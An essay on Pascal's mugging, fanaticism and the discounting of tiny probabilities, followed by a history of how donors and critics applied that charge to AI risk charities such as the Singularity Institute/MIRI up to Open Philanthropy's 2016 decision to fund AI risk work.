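This is enough to deal with a mugger who promises to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives. His story involves magic powers and a world outside this one, which probably take more than 332 bits to describe in full. Since 2³³² is about 10¹⁰⁰, the expected number of lives saved is less than one. But if he promises to save 10^(10^100) lives, his story would have to take more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits to describe to offset the promise. It is hardly longer than before, because the new number takes only a few symbols to write.

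The arrow notation from Yudkowsky's story makes the mismatch worse. Suppose each extra arrow makes a hypothesis ten bits longer, which divides its probability by 1,024. Going from 3↑3 to 3↑↑3 raises the number of lives from 27 to about 7.6 trillion, so the expected number of lives still grows by a factor of about 276 million. The next arrow increases it by a far larger factor.

When the agent adds up these products to get an expected value, the terms keep growing. The sum doesn't converge, so the agent can't compare paying the mugger with keeping the money or doing anything else. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) considered this worse than losing five dollars. Predictions don't have this problem. No hypothesis can give an event a probability above 1, so the contributions of more complex hypotheses quickly become negligible.

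Some readers replied that the stranger might be just as likely to kill the people if he were paid, so the two possibilities cancel out. This works only if the two probabilities are exactly equal. With so many lives at stake, even a tiny difference between them would determine whether paying has the higher expected value. The stranger's threat probably creates such a difference, because people do what they say more often than chance would predict.

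Karnofsky's formula, which adjusts a claimed value of X to X/(X² + 1), doesn't obviously solve the problem. Yudkowsky's agent already makes Bayesian adjustments, but its prior gives far more probability to enormous payoffs than Karnofsky's bell curve does. Anyone who prefers the bell curve has to explain why a world that allows a huge payoff is so much less likely than an equally simple world that doesn't. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue. In it, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own expected utilities, and the two consider how far this would protect him from future muggers.

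Ordinary charities involve numbers far too small to raise this problem. Yudkowsky pointed out that it takes numbers on the scale of 10^(10^100) to outweigh the penalty for complexity, while the visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. He didn't count Bostrom's dialogue as an example, because Bostrom's mugger offers only 10¹⁸ days of life, and Yudkowsky would be willing to assign a probability below one in 10¹⁸ to a random stranger having magic powers.

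### Three charges with one name

Critics who call a charity's argument a Pascal's mugging may mean that the charity's chance of success is tiny, that nothing supports the stated chance, or that no evidence could count against the argument, and all three objections apply to the mugger's argument.

Only the first charge applies to the fair draw with ten million tickets, since the buyer knows the odds and would stop buying if she learned that someone had already won. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) gives a less artificial example. His mugger wants a pint of beer and argues from plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny but realistic chance that an everyday action affects it.

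A probability can be unsupported without being small. A promoter might ask for $1 million for a new vaccine and say that it has a 20% chance of saving 10,000 people. The expected value would be 2,000 lives, but he has no laboratory results and can't name a similar vaccine that worked, so he has no basis for the 20%. His claim can still be tested, because a trial could show that he is wrong.

In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2025) objects to how some people who argue for helping future generations answer doubts about a claim. They give the claim a 1% chance and observe that 1% of an enormous benefit is still enormous. Countless claims about the distant future compete with one another, so most of them must have very low probabilities. For example, Thorstad would readily give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to a future in which everyone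 has to listen to Christmas carols for ever. Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers he criticised, replied that he had used 1% only to illustrate how expected value works. An unproven claim can matter a great deal if it has a 1% chance of being true, but that doesn't show that any particular claim has such a chance.

An argument can also be immune to evidence when the project it supports is sound. Suppose an asteroid-tracking charity has good data showing that it has a 1% chance of preventing a disaster. Its fundraiser adds that donors should give even if the chance is one in a trillion trillion, because the future is so valuable. The 1% chance is neither tiny nor unsupported, but the fundraiser's argument doesn't rely on it. A blogger whom Thorstad quotes goes further, arguing that any nonzero chance of creating infinitely many happy minds makes the expected number infinite. No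 observation can reduce a chance to exactly zero, so none could weaken his argument.

This last fault is in the argument, so a donor who notices it should ignore that argument and look for a better one rather than conclude that the charity is bad.

Yudkowsky came to regret the name "Pascal's mugging". In *Pascal's Muggle* he complained that people applied it to any high-stakes charitable appeal that made them feel mugged, whether or not the probability was low. A surgeon with a 30% chance of saving a patient and a government preparing for a one-in-ten chance of war both face high stakes, but neither is in Pascal's position, because those probabilities aren't tiny. Large stakes are a reason to check the probability, but they don't prove that it is small.

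### Hanson's leverage penalty

One way to resist the mugger is to assign his claim a lower probability the more people it involves. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason to do this. If X people exist, only a few of them can be in a position to decide the fate of all X, so a person picked at random has roughly a 1 in X chance of being one of them. Yudkowsky called this reduction in probability a leverage penalty. It offsets the size of the promise, because a 1/X probability of saving X lives always has an expected value of one life.

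Saving one expected life for five dollars is still an excellent bargain by GiveWell's standards. The sum over all hypotheses also diverges, because a 1/n chance of saving n lives adds one expected life for every possible n. Yudkowsky therefore combined the leverage penalty with a complexity penalty.

The problem with this cure is that it rules out believing the mugger even when he offers strong evidence. In Yudkowsky's story, he tears open the sky, and a giant image of him appears at a keyboard with a button that will save 10^(10^100) people. Someone whose prior is 1 in 10^(10^100) still can't believe him, because changing her mind would take about 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, far more than human senses can deliver in a lifetime. Yudkowsky called such a person a Pascal's Muggle. She would also have to reject a simple physical theory that fitted every astronomical observation if it implied that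 humanity's descendants could number 10^(10^100).

She might still pay. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest. Her probability rises from 1/X to a billion/X, and her expected number of lives saved rises to a billion, whatever X is. She then responds in proportion to the evidence and ignores the size of the promise, which seems sensible. But Yudkowsky was uneasy that she would pay while believing the man is almost certainly lying. He had no better proposal, and described the problem as wide open.

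The penalty weakens claims about the real universe much less. Yudkowsky supposed that the universe could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the 10¹¹ or so humans who have ever lived are collectively responsible for all of it. The prior probability of being in that position is about 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome. He thought that anyone can get this much by looking around, since nearly everything people see is evidence that they live on Earth at an early stage of history. This assumes that appearances are accurate. If simulations of early humans greatly outnumber the originals, most people who see such evidence are simulated and have correspondingly less influence.

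### A chain of gambles

The leverage penalty works by changing what someone believes, so it can't help when the probabilities are already known. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how difficult such cases are. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten times as many years but is slightly less likely to work, and then he repeats the offer. In the paper, each exchange lowers the chance by 0.1%, and after 50,000 exchanges the person has almost no chance of getting any extra life. If each exchange lowers the chance by 1%, 2,000 exchanges are enough to make it tiny.

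| Exchanges | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.00004 |
| 2,000 | 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 0.000000002 |

Each exchange looks very good. It makes the prize ten times as large and lowers the chance of getting it by a hundredth of its current value, so the expected number of years is multiplied by 9.9. But someone who accepts every exchange gives up a guaranteed year of life for a chance of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at a much longer life, and almost certainly dies that night.

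Suppose every ticket is better than the one before it. Ticket 2 is then better than ticket 1, which is better than ticket 0, so if "better than" is transitive, ticket 2 is also better than ticket 0. Repeating this step shows that ticket 2,000 is better than ticket 0. The chain can continue down to any chance above zero, and it can start with any prize, however good. So any sure good is worse than an arbitrarily small chance of some sufficiently vast good. Most philosophers now call this fanaticism, though Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness.

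Anyone who wants to avoid fanaticism must therefore reject one of the two assumptions. She can deny that "better than" is transitive, but then she prefers each ticket to the one before and also prefers the first to the last, so a trader could lead her in a circle and charge a fee for each swap. Beckstead and Thomas largely leave this option aside. Otherwise she must refuse one of the exchanges, which commits her to what they call timidity, the view that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a 1% fall in the chance of getting it.

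A second chain shows how timidity differs from ordinary caution. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 people. An engineer can make the machine save 10,000 instead, but it will then have a 1% chance of failing, in which case it saves only 999. A further change keeps the same failure rate but raises the first number to 100,000 and lowers the second to 998. Each change makes the machine save ten times as many people if it works and at most one fewer if it fails, and it is 99 times as likely to work as to fail. After 1,000 such changes, there is a 0.099 probability that the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people, and it saves nobody if it fails. A timid person may have to say that the original machine was at least as good as this one, and so must object to at least one of the changes, even though each seems excellent.

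### Putting a limit on value

The most natural reason to refuse one of the devil's exchanges is that there is a limit to how good an outcome can be. If 10¹⁰ years of happy life are already close to that limit, ten times as many are hardly better and don't justify even a small extra risk. Expected-value reasoning implies fanaticism if value has no upper limit and timidity if it does.

Limiting how much any outcome can be worth also blocks the mugger's argument. Suppose the limit is ten billion lives. At the odds Pascal gives in Bostrom's dialogue, one in 10 quadrillion, the mugger's promise is then worth at most a millionth of a life, however much he raises it. Five dollars given to a good charity does more, saving about a thousandth of a life. If there is also a limit on how bad outcomes can be, Yudkowsky's sum converges too, because the values in it can no longer outgrow the shrinking probabilities.

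This is the neatest cure, but it leads to some strange choices. Beckstead and Thomas describe two gambles on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | An hour of misery |
| Second gamble | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | An hour and one second of misery |

If 10¹⁰ years are close enough to the limit, the extra years in the second gamble are worth less than avoiding a second of misery, so the first gamble is better. This choice involves no tiny probabilities.

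A limit on total value also makes faraway events relevant to our decisions. If enough good things have happened in distant galaxies, total value is already close to the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty adds almost nothing to it. A limit can even favour actions that are very unlikely to help anyone. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that its happy past was a fabrication. If the past really was happy, a benefit for everybody alive now adds almost nothing to the total. The inhabitants might therefore do better to choose an action that would help only a few people, and only in the very unlikely case that the records are false.

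*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) raises a different objection by showing that if the value of a population is the sum of its members' well-being, a theory with bounded utility sometimes recommends an option that is better for no one and worse for some people. A lower limit on utility is also harder to accept than an upper one, because few people believe that another million years of torture would barely worsen a world that already contains a great deal of it.

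### Ignoring very small probabilities

Someone can also refuse the mugger by treating any chance below some threshold as zero. Monton (2019) recommends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people who maximise expected utility can end up needlessly poor and close to death. The idea goes back at least to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli.

Its defenders don't agree on the threshold. *Summary: Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Kosonen's work, reports that the eighteenth-century French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, because most people ignore that risk. His compatriot and contemporary, the mathematician Condorcet, chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. Thorstad rounds Condorcet's figure to 10⁻⁵, and gives 10⁻⁶ for the mathematician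 Émile Borel and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for Monton. According to the Forum post, Monton regards the right threshold as "subjective within reason".

| Proposed by | Threshold | First ticket in the devil's chain that falls below it |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 917 |
| Condorcet | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,183 |
| Borel | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,375 |
| Monton | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3,506 |

The highest threshold is 200 billion times the lowest. Under Monton's, the dying person could make all 2,000 exchanges, but under the other three she would have to stop well before the last one.

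A simple threshold also fails in ordinary cases. In *How to discount small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) imagines a game that picks a whole number at random from −1 up to some large limit and pays that many dollars. If the limit is two million, the player loses a dollar at worst and wins about a million on average. But each number has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being picked, so someone using Borel's threshold would have to ignore every possible result.

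Beckstead and Thomas avoid this with what they call tail discounting, which arranges the outcomes from worst to best and discounts only the extremes. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, the player would set aside the worst and best millionth of the results, except to break ties, and take the expected value of the rest. This handles Pruss's game, but it still treats chances just above and just below the threshold completely differently. Saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability below the threshold would be no better than saving one life with a probability above it, even if the two probabilities differ by only a few trillionths of a per cent.

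More recent work has found problems with every precise version. Cibinel (2023) argues that any exact procedure, including tail discounting, either produces verdicts much like those of fanaticism or leads to circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context doesn't help. Kosonen examines a series of trades that can guarantee that someone who discounts small probabilities ends up worse off, and considers this a difficult challenge. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that the results depend on how someone divides up the possibilities.

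Driving shows why the division matters. Thorstad quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who put the risk of dying on a 500-mile drive at about one in a million. That is below Condorcet's threshold, so a driver who took it literally would have no safety reason to wear a seat belt for the journey. If she drives 500,000 miles in her life, the total risk is about one in a thousand, and the belt is worth wearing. The threshold doesn't determine whether she should count the risk per journey or per lifetime. Donors have the same difficulty, since one gift has a much smaller chance of averting a disaster than all the gifts to a cause together. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, found it hard to think of any view that undermines mainstream projects for the far future without also undermining seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

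Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* makes a distinction that could rescue part of the idea. Someone might round down low objective chances, such as the odds in a fair draw, or only low credences that reflect her own uncertainty about the world, such as her belief that a stranger has magic powers. The second policy would let her refuse the mugger and still buy the lottery ticket. It fits people's behavior fairly well, because nobody can tell from introspection whether a belief deserves one chance in 10¹² or one in 10¹⁵. But it can't help with the devil's tickets, whose odds are given in the story.

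### Accepting fanaticism

Some philosophers think fanaticism is true and that people reject it only because they can't imagine very large numbers. Hayden Wilkinson is its best-known defender. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on bed nets that will certainly prevent one death or on speculative research with a tiny chance of an astronomically large benefit. He argues that the research is the better choice if the benefit is large enough.

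Besides a chain of gambles like the devil's, he uses an argument about ancient history. The donor wants the world to contain as much value as possible, but she doesn't know how much there was in some lost civilisation. With enough uncertainty of the right kind, the research is at least as likely as the bed nets to bring the total up to any given level, and more likely for some levels, so she should choose it. But if she rejects fanaticism, she would choose the nets once archaeologists told her how much value there had been, whatever the figure was. She would therefore be choosing the research knowing that she would regret it if she learned the figure.

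Wilkinson's principle is that one option isn't better than another if you know it wouldn't be better once you learned the answer to some question, whatever the answer was. Jeffrey Sanford Russell replied that a fanatic can't accept this principle either. He uses the St Petersburg game, which pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible result adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite. To someone who puts no limit on value, the game is therefore worth more than any prize it can pay.

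Now suppose there are two separate games, and the first pays one extra unit whatever happens. The first is plainly better. But once it is over, it has paid some finite amount, such as 5 or 1,025, and whatever the amount, a fanatic would rather have the second game, which she hasn't played yet. By Wilkinson's principle, the first game then can't be better, which is a contradiction. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar game for anyone who accepts fanaticism, even if she doesn't maximise expected value.

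The reply removes one argument for fanaticism but doesn't refute it. The trouble comes from games with infinitely many possible results, but Kosonen discusses arguments for fanaticism that rely on principles restricted to simpler gambles. Fanatics also have a problem with infinite payoffs. Someone who prefers a tiny chance of a long enough finite life to a guaranteed hundred years must also prefer the same chance of living for ever. This holds for any chance above zero, so she faces Pascal's original wager again.

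Every position in this debate has some consequence that most people find absurd. A critic who objects to a charity only because its chance of success is tiny is therefore relying on a disputed solution. The critic has a much stronger objection if he can show that nothing supports the stated probability, since everyone in the debate agrees that an expected value is only as reliable as the probabilities behind it.

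### Testing a charity's argument

A donor can start by comparing the stated chance with risks that people routinely act on. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, classes 10⁻¹⁰ as reasonably Pascalian and 10⁻² as definitely not, and suggests one in a million as a very conservative dividing line. A one-in-a-thousand risk is well above that line. Other things being equal, a problem with that risk is a hundred times less pressing than one with a one-in-ten risk, which may be a reason to work on something else, but declining it does not avoid a Pascal's mugging.

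People can easily reach a tiny probability without noticing. If a charity's supporters answer five independent objections by saying that each still leaves a 1% chance that they are right, the combined chance is one in ten billion. Thorstad warns that even the most optimistic estimates can survive only so many such concessions. The donor should multiply these chances together before deciding whether the result is large.

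She should then ask where the probability came from. Good sources include a record of similar projects and a model that has made successful predictions. If the figure is a guess, she can ask whether someone with different hopes could have used the same method to reach a figure a thousand times smaller, or an equal chance that the project does harm. This is similar to the old objection to Pascal's wager that a god who rewards only atheists is about as easy to imagine as one who rewards believers.

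The size of a promise should also affect the probability that it will be kept. Bostrom's Pascal overlooks this when he gives the same probability for every offer. If a charity doubled the number of lives it claimed it could save, a donor should expect the claim to need more evidence. If the charity would give the same probability for saving a million lives as for saving a trillion, it probably hasn't estimated either probability.

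To find out whether an argument is immune to evidence, she can ask what discovery would lead its supporters to stop giving. GiveWell's case for deworming is not immune. If further research led GiveWell to count 1% of the measured income gain instead of 13%, its estimate for the Indian grants would fall from 8 times the cash benchmark to about 0.6, and it would have no reason to pay for the treatment. The mugger would still tell his victim to pay if she cut the probability she gives his claim by the same proportion, or by a factor of a trillion.

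Finally, she can leave out the largest payoffs and see how much of the case remains. Kaas's asteroid programme does well on this test, because it is about half as good as GiveWell's top charities even if she counts only people now alive.

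## The charge against AI risk charities before 2016

Before 2016, people who compared AI risk work to a Pascal's mugging were usually thinking of the Singularity Institute, a small charity that renamed itself MIRI in 2013. It employed Yudkowsky and warned that a machine much more intelligent than humans could kill everyone unless somebody first worked out how to make it safe. Critics often cited a calculation that Anna Salamon, one of its researchers, presented in 2009.

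### Eight lives per dollar

Salamon gave the talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference on future technology that the Institute had helped to found. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists it as "How much it matters to know what matters: A back of the envelope calculation". She wanted people to write down rough numbers before making large decisions, and she used AI as her example. The LessWrong post *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* repeats her four inputs. Each input assumes that the earlier ones hold, so the four are multiplied together.

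| Step | Salamon's figure | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds advanced AI before humanity dies out in another way | 80% | 80% |
| Without safeguards, it kills everyone | 80% | 64% |
| Humanity manages to create safeguards | 40% | 26% |
| Current work is the reason it manages | 30% | 7.7% |

Salamon estimated a 7% chance that current work saves humanity. With about 7 billion people alive, that is roughly 500 million expected lives saved, even if future generations count for nothing. She told the audience that this meant something like 800 lives for every $100 of funding, or eight per dollar, which implies that she spread the 500 million lives over about $60 million of spending.

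A sceptical reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) guessed that 7% was the chance of the world ending. Salamon's inputs imply a chance of about 38%, even after allowing for safeguards.

An error in any input changes the result by the same factor, but some inputs could be much further off than others. If the chance of anyone ever building advanced AI were 40% instead of 80%, the result would only halve. The 30% could be thousands of times too high, because it requires that humanity survives with the current work and would have died out without it, and some university or company might have done the same work later. The $60 million is just as uncertain, since nobody knew what it would cost to make AI safe. The result therefore depends mainly on the two figures with the least evidence behind them.

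Even so, the estimate could fall a long way without changing a donor's decision. Saving eight lives per dollar is 36,000 times as good as saving one life for $4,500, which is around the middle of GiveWell's range for its top charities. The 30% would have to fall to about one in 120,000 for the two to be equal.

The LessWrong post raised a different objection, that the donation might do harm. Its author gave a 20% chance to "clean" AI, which people could understand in theory before building it, and a 60% chance to "messy" AI, which they could develop only by experiment. Salamon's 7% applied only to the clean case, so the author multiplied it by 20% to get 1.4%. Slightly lower inputs for the messy case gave 3%, or 1.8% after multiplying by 60%. But the two cases called for different research, and the author worried that the Institute's focus on clean AI would get in the way of making messy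 AI safe. If the clean work displaced all the messy work, humanity's chances would fall by 0.4 percentage points. That change of sign matters far more than the fivefold cut from 7% to 1.4%, which makes little difference to an estimate that starts 36,000 times ahead. Once the sign is negative, the enormous stakes count against the donation.

The Institute had chosen this focus deliberately. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, compared safe AI to autopilot software, which engineers design differently from ordinary programs because they want guarantees about its behaviour. He also thought the fastest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge". The large neural networks built since then look much more like a kluge than like autopilot software.

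Another LessWrong post, *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, reached a similarly enormous figure by a different method. Its author assumed that the risk from AI was 10% and that 30% of researchers did not take safety seriously but could be persuaded to. At $100,000 a year for a graduate student, the model implied that each dollar reduces the risk of extinction by three in a billion. The author calculated this as a little over two lives per dollar and was "instantly suspicious of the model". That calculation was also wrong by a factor of ten, since three in a billion of 7 billion people is 21 lives.

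### Why a 7% chance looked Pascalian

A 7% chance is far larger than the one in 10 quadrillion that Pascal assigns to the mugger's promise in Bostrom's version. Critics of Salamon's estimate mostly made only one of the three charges called Pascal's mugging, that nothing supported the probabilities. One commenter on *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* called the 80% chance of AI killing everyone "entirely devoid of content".

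Others objected to the size of the estimate. During the Institute's 2011 fundraising drive, one sceptic argued, much as Karnofsky had, that a sensible prior gives a very low probability to anything that saves eight lives per dollar. The sceptic guessed that even unlimited funding would reduce the total risk by only about 1%, and didn't trust anyone to estimate probabilities that small. The probability really was tiny when measured per dollar, since one dollar's share of Salamon's 7% is about one in a billion.

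Salamon had warned her audience not to trust the calculation too much. But she also said that she had discussed it with many people and that "the bargain seems robust", because a slower, more gradual arrival of AI might lower the figure only tenfold. Like the 99.99% discount, a tenfold cut couldn't have changed the conclusion.

Salamon's estimate influenced donors. Wildeford, who later questioned hits-based giving, wrote during the 2011 drive that he would give to the Institute if the claim was true. Kaas used the same figure in his 2013 essay on priors. That year Muehlhauser said in an online discussion that he thought the estimate was much less robust than Salamon had suggested. She agreed, and added that her estimate of what a donation achieves had fallen since 2009 but was still high.

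### Karnofsky's "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute"

Karnofsky published his own assessment, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, on LessWrong in May 2012. He considered reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy and planned to investigate it further, but he objected to the Institute and its plan.

The Institute hoped to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI, AI with goals that are safe for humanity. Karnofsky thought that any very powerful AI built to pursue such goals would be extraordinarily dangerous, however good the theory looked, because a single undetected mistake could be fatal. He believed the risk of a catastrophe would probably rise if people accepted the Institute's arguments.

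Karnofsky also thought the Institute had neglected a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool because it displays the best route and the driver decides whether to take it, whereas an agent acts on its own conclusions. He expected that even a very advanced AI could work as a tool, and that people could use it to study the dangers of agents before building any.

His third objection was that the Institute's scenario required many things to be true at once. For example, advanced AI would have to be an agent, the Institute's theory would have to fit whatever design succeeded, and its builders would have to use the theory. In Salamon's calculation, the 30% covers all of these conditions.

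He was no more impressed by the organisation. He saw few endorsements from people with relevant achievements, and little effort to test its ideas where outsiders could prove them wrong. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he knew of no accomplishments that supported this. He also saw a gap between the Institute's goals and its daily work. Notes on the website of Open Philanthropy (2011) give some idea of what he meant. Yudkowsky was turning his online essays into two books on rationality, and Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas into academic journals.

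Karnofsky separately addressed an argument he often heard from supporters, that the stakes justified a donation if there was "even an infinitesimal chance that it is right". He called this a form of Pascal's mugging and referred readers to his 2011 articles. But he pointed out that Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar, a former president of the Institute, had rejected the argument too.

He concluded that withholding money from the Institute would probably help its mission more than donating would. He said that many things could change his mind. Judging by his complaints, these probably included a convincing answer to the objection about tools, support from accomplished people outside the Institute's circle, and success that outsiders could verify.

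The Institute accepted much of the criticism. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, said that the complaints were generally either correct, especially those about past competence, or wrong for reasons the Institute had never clearly explained in writing. He pointed to recent improvements such as a strategic plan and monthly progress reports. Karnofsky counted this candour in the Institute's favour.

Yudkowsky disputed the point about tools. He argued that a driver can check a route at a glance because everyone knows what a good route is, but a plan to cure a disease or reform an economy may have thousands of consequences that no user could check. The software would have to choose which plans to show and which consequences to mention, so it would need a good understanding of what people value. Making a tool safe would therefore require much of the same research. This is a strong reply to the claim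 that tools make the research unnecessary, but a weaker reply to Karnofsky's doubts about whether the Institute was the right group to do it.

### Yudkowsky's medium-probability answer

Karnofsky returned to the subject in 2013, writing in his comments on Kaas's essay that many readers thought a Pascalian argument was enough to make a charity outstanding. Yudkowsky asked who these readers were and repeated that "x-risk folk should not argue from low probabilities of large impacts".

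He had two reasons. One was that some ways of reducing existential risk have at least a medium chance of working, so donors who can choose freely should prefer them to any long shot. He made an exception for people who would give either to asteroid defence or to nothing. The other reason was that someone who says the probability can be as small as you like no longer has to care what is true or engage with critics.

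He was willing to apply this to his own colleagues. Before watching a recording of Salamon's talk, he promised to disown it if she gave the project no more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world, because he would not take on a long-term project at those odds. He compared the 7% he found there to the odds at which sensible people start an internet company. He didn't endorse her inputs, and he thought the 80% figures looked suspiciously moderate, as if someone had chosen them to sound reasonable.

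He also addressed the one-in-a-billion share, arguing that any large project that must either succeed or fail gives each dollar a tiny share of the result. He thought the argument would be Pascalian only if the whole effort had a tiny chance of success.

This position is much better than Salamon's claim of robustness, because evidence can count against it. If the effort has almost no chance of success, its supporters should do something else. But Yudkowsky gave little evidence that a medium-probability project existed. He argued mainly that on a planet like this one there ought to be something a group of like-minded people could do. One critic replied that no donor could reasonably be 30% confident of having picked the one organisation that would prevent extinction. The 2011 sceptic's guess of 1% is twenty times Yudkowsky's cut-off, so it is less damaging than it looks, but it describes what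 unlimited money could do, not what the Institute could.

### The Vox essay and Scott Alexander's reply

The charge reached a much larger audience in August 2015, when the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote in Vox about a conference of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Matthews supported the movement but worried that AI was taking attention from causes such as global poverty and animal welfare.

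He took his main example from Bostrom, who had estimated that the future could contain 10⁵⁴ years of human life, or 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each, if people spread to other stars and learn to run minds on computers. Bostrom gave this estimate only a 1% chance of being right and calculated that reducing existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives.

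That is 10²⁰ lives, but Bostrom's inputs multiply to 10³⁰. This error of a factor of ten billion doesn't change the conclusion, though it would in almost any other calculation.

Matthews objected that the probabilities in such arguments are made up. A $1,000 donation to MIRI might cut the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷, which would save 10³⁵ people when multiplied by 10⁵² lives. Or it might cut the risk by only about 10⁻⁶⁵, which would save a ten-trillionth of a person. Matthews didn't believe that anyone understood the risks well enough to tell these two probabilities apart, and the argument works only if somebody can. The same $1,000 would save about a fifth of a life at GiveWell's top charities, so the donation to MIRI saves more lives if it reduces the risk by more than about 2 × 10⁻⁵³.

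Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a popular blog, replied within days. He agreed that the argument was on shaky ground, but said that the AI risk movement "neither depends on it nor uses it very often". He also argued that Matthews's smaller number was absurdly small. He imagined that a researcher is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado lifts him into the air, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. Meanwhile, a presidential election between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders ends in a tie, and the researcher wins the lottery for the second time in a row. Alexander put the chance of all this at about 10⁻⁶⁵, and argued that a donation was surely more likely than that to pay for research that prevents a disaster.

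Alexander also defended made-up numbers in general. A rough guess can settle a question when the gap between the options is larger than any plausible error. He gave the example of a doctor who adds about 4 years of healthy life to her patients each year, but could add about 300 by giving a tenth of her salary to a good charity. Nobody knows the first figure precisely, but even if it were fifty times too low, the donation would still do more good.

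Matthews was right that people choose numbers like 10⁻⁶⁵ without thinking about what they mean. Probabilities that low do exist, as Karnofsky's example of a number picked between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰ shows, but Matthews gave no reason to think that a donation's chance of helping is that low.

However, Matthews was talking about how much a donation changes the risk, which is the chance that it prevents a catastrophe minus the chance that it causes one. If a project has a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 0.8% chance of causing one, the net benefit is 0.2%, only five times smaller than it first appeared. If the chance of causing one is 1.2%, the project does enormous expected harm. The tornado story shows that the chance of helping is not absurdly small, but it can't show that helping is more likely than doing damage. In 2012, Karnofsky had thought that the Institute's plan might well do damage.

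Alexander also pointed out that scientists know roughly how often giant asteroids hit the Earth, and that the probability is far higher than 10⁻⁶⁵. Anyone who dismissed AI risk would therefore still face the same argument about asteroids. That is a fair reply to someone who wants to dismiss every existential risk, but it doesn't help a donor judge MIRI.

### Who argued from tiny probabilities

Some of the Institute's supporters did argue this way, and Karnofsky wrote that he often heard the argument from them. One LessWrong commenter claimed that giving the Institute a dollar a year would save an expected 10¹⁸ lives. When another reader suggested that distant lives might count for less, the commenter replied that even a discount of 5% a year for 300 years would divide the total by only 2.3 million.

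Bostrom is a harder case. In the sentence Matthews quoted, he values an almost immeasurably small reduction in risk at more than a billion lives, and a fundraiser could use that reasoning to defend practically any project. But Bostrom used the tiny number to show how much is at stake, not to estimate the risk itself. The same 2013 paper reports that people who had studied existential risk typically put it at 10–20% for this century. He had also written the best-known version of the mugger's story, so he knew where such reasoning could lead.

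Salamon's probabilities were not small, but her claim that the bargain was robust encouraged donors to stop worrying about whether those probabilities were right. Alexander said that the movement didn't need the argument from tiny probabilities, but he spent most of his reply defending it. Yudkowsky, Vassar and Muehlhauser wanted donors to give only if the Institute had a real chance of success. The charge therefore applied to some of the Institute's supporters, but mostly not to the people who ran it. Having rejected the argument from tiny probabilities, the Institute's leaders needed evidence that their own chance of success was much larger, and the most explicit public estimate before 2016 was Salamon's 30%.

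## Open Philanthropy's 2016 case for funding AI risk work

In May 2016, four years after advising against donations to the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. He still rejected the argument from tiny probabilities. He argued instead that AI had a real chance of transforming the world within 20 years, and that he had studied the question long enough to estimate the probability.

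### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Karnofsky explained the change in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he released that September. He first heard the argument about AI risk in 2007 and could follow its basic logic, but he thought the most important fact about it was that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed it. He assumed that computer scientists had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to make them. By 2012 he thought he had identified one, the distinction between tools and agents.

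Over the next three years he found little sign of these counterarguments. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI, and gathered that most of their colleagues had no particular reason for dismissing the risk but were uninterested or worried about looking unserious. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how a very capable machine with the wrong goals could destroy humanity. Karnofsky thought its message was much the same as the Institute's, only clearer, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it won a lot of praise. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, agreed that the problem was real, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher argue that advanced systems would be tools. A conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that his old explanation for why researchers dismissed the risk was wrong.

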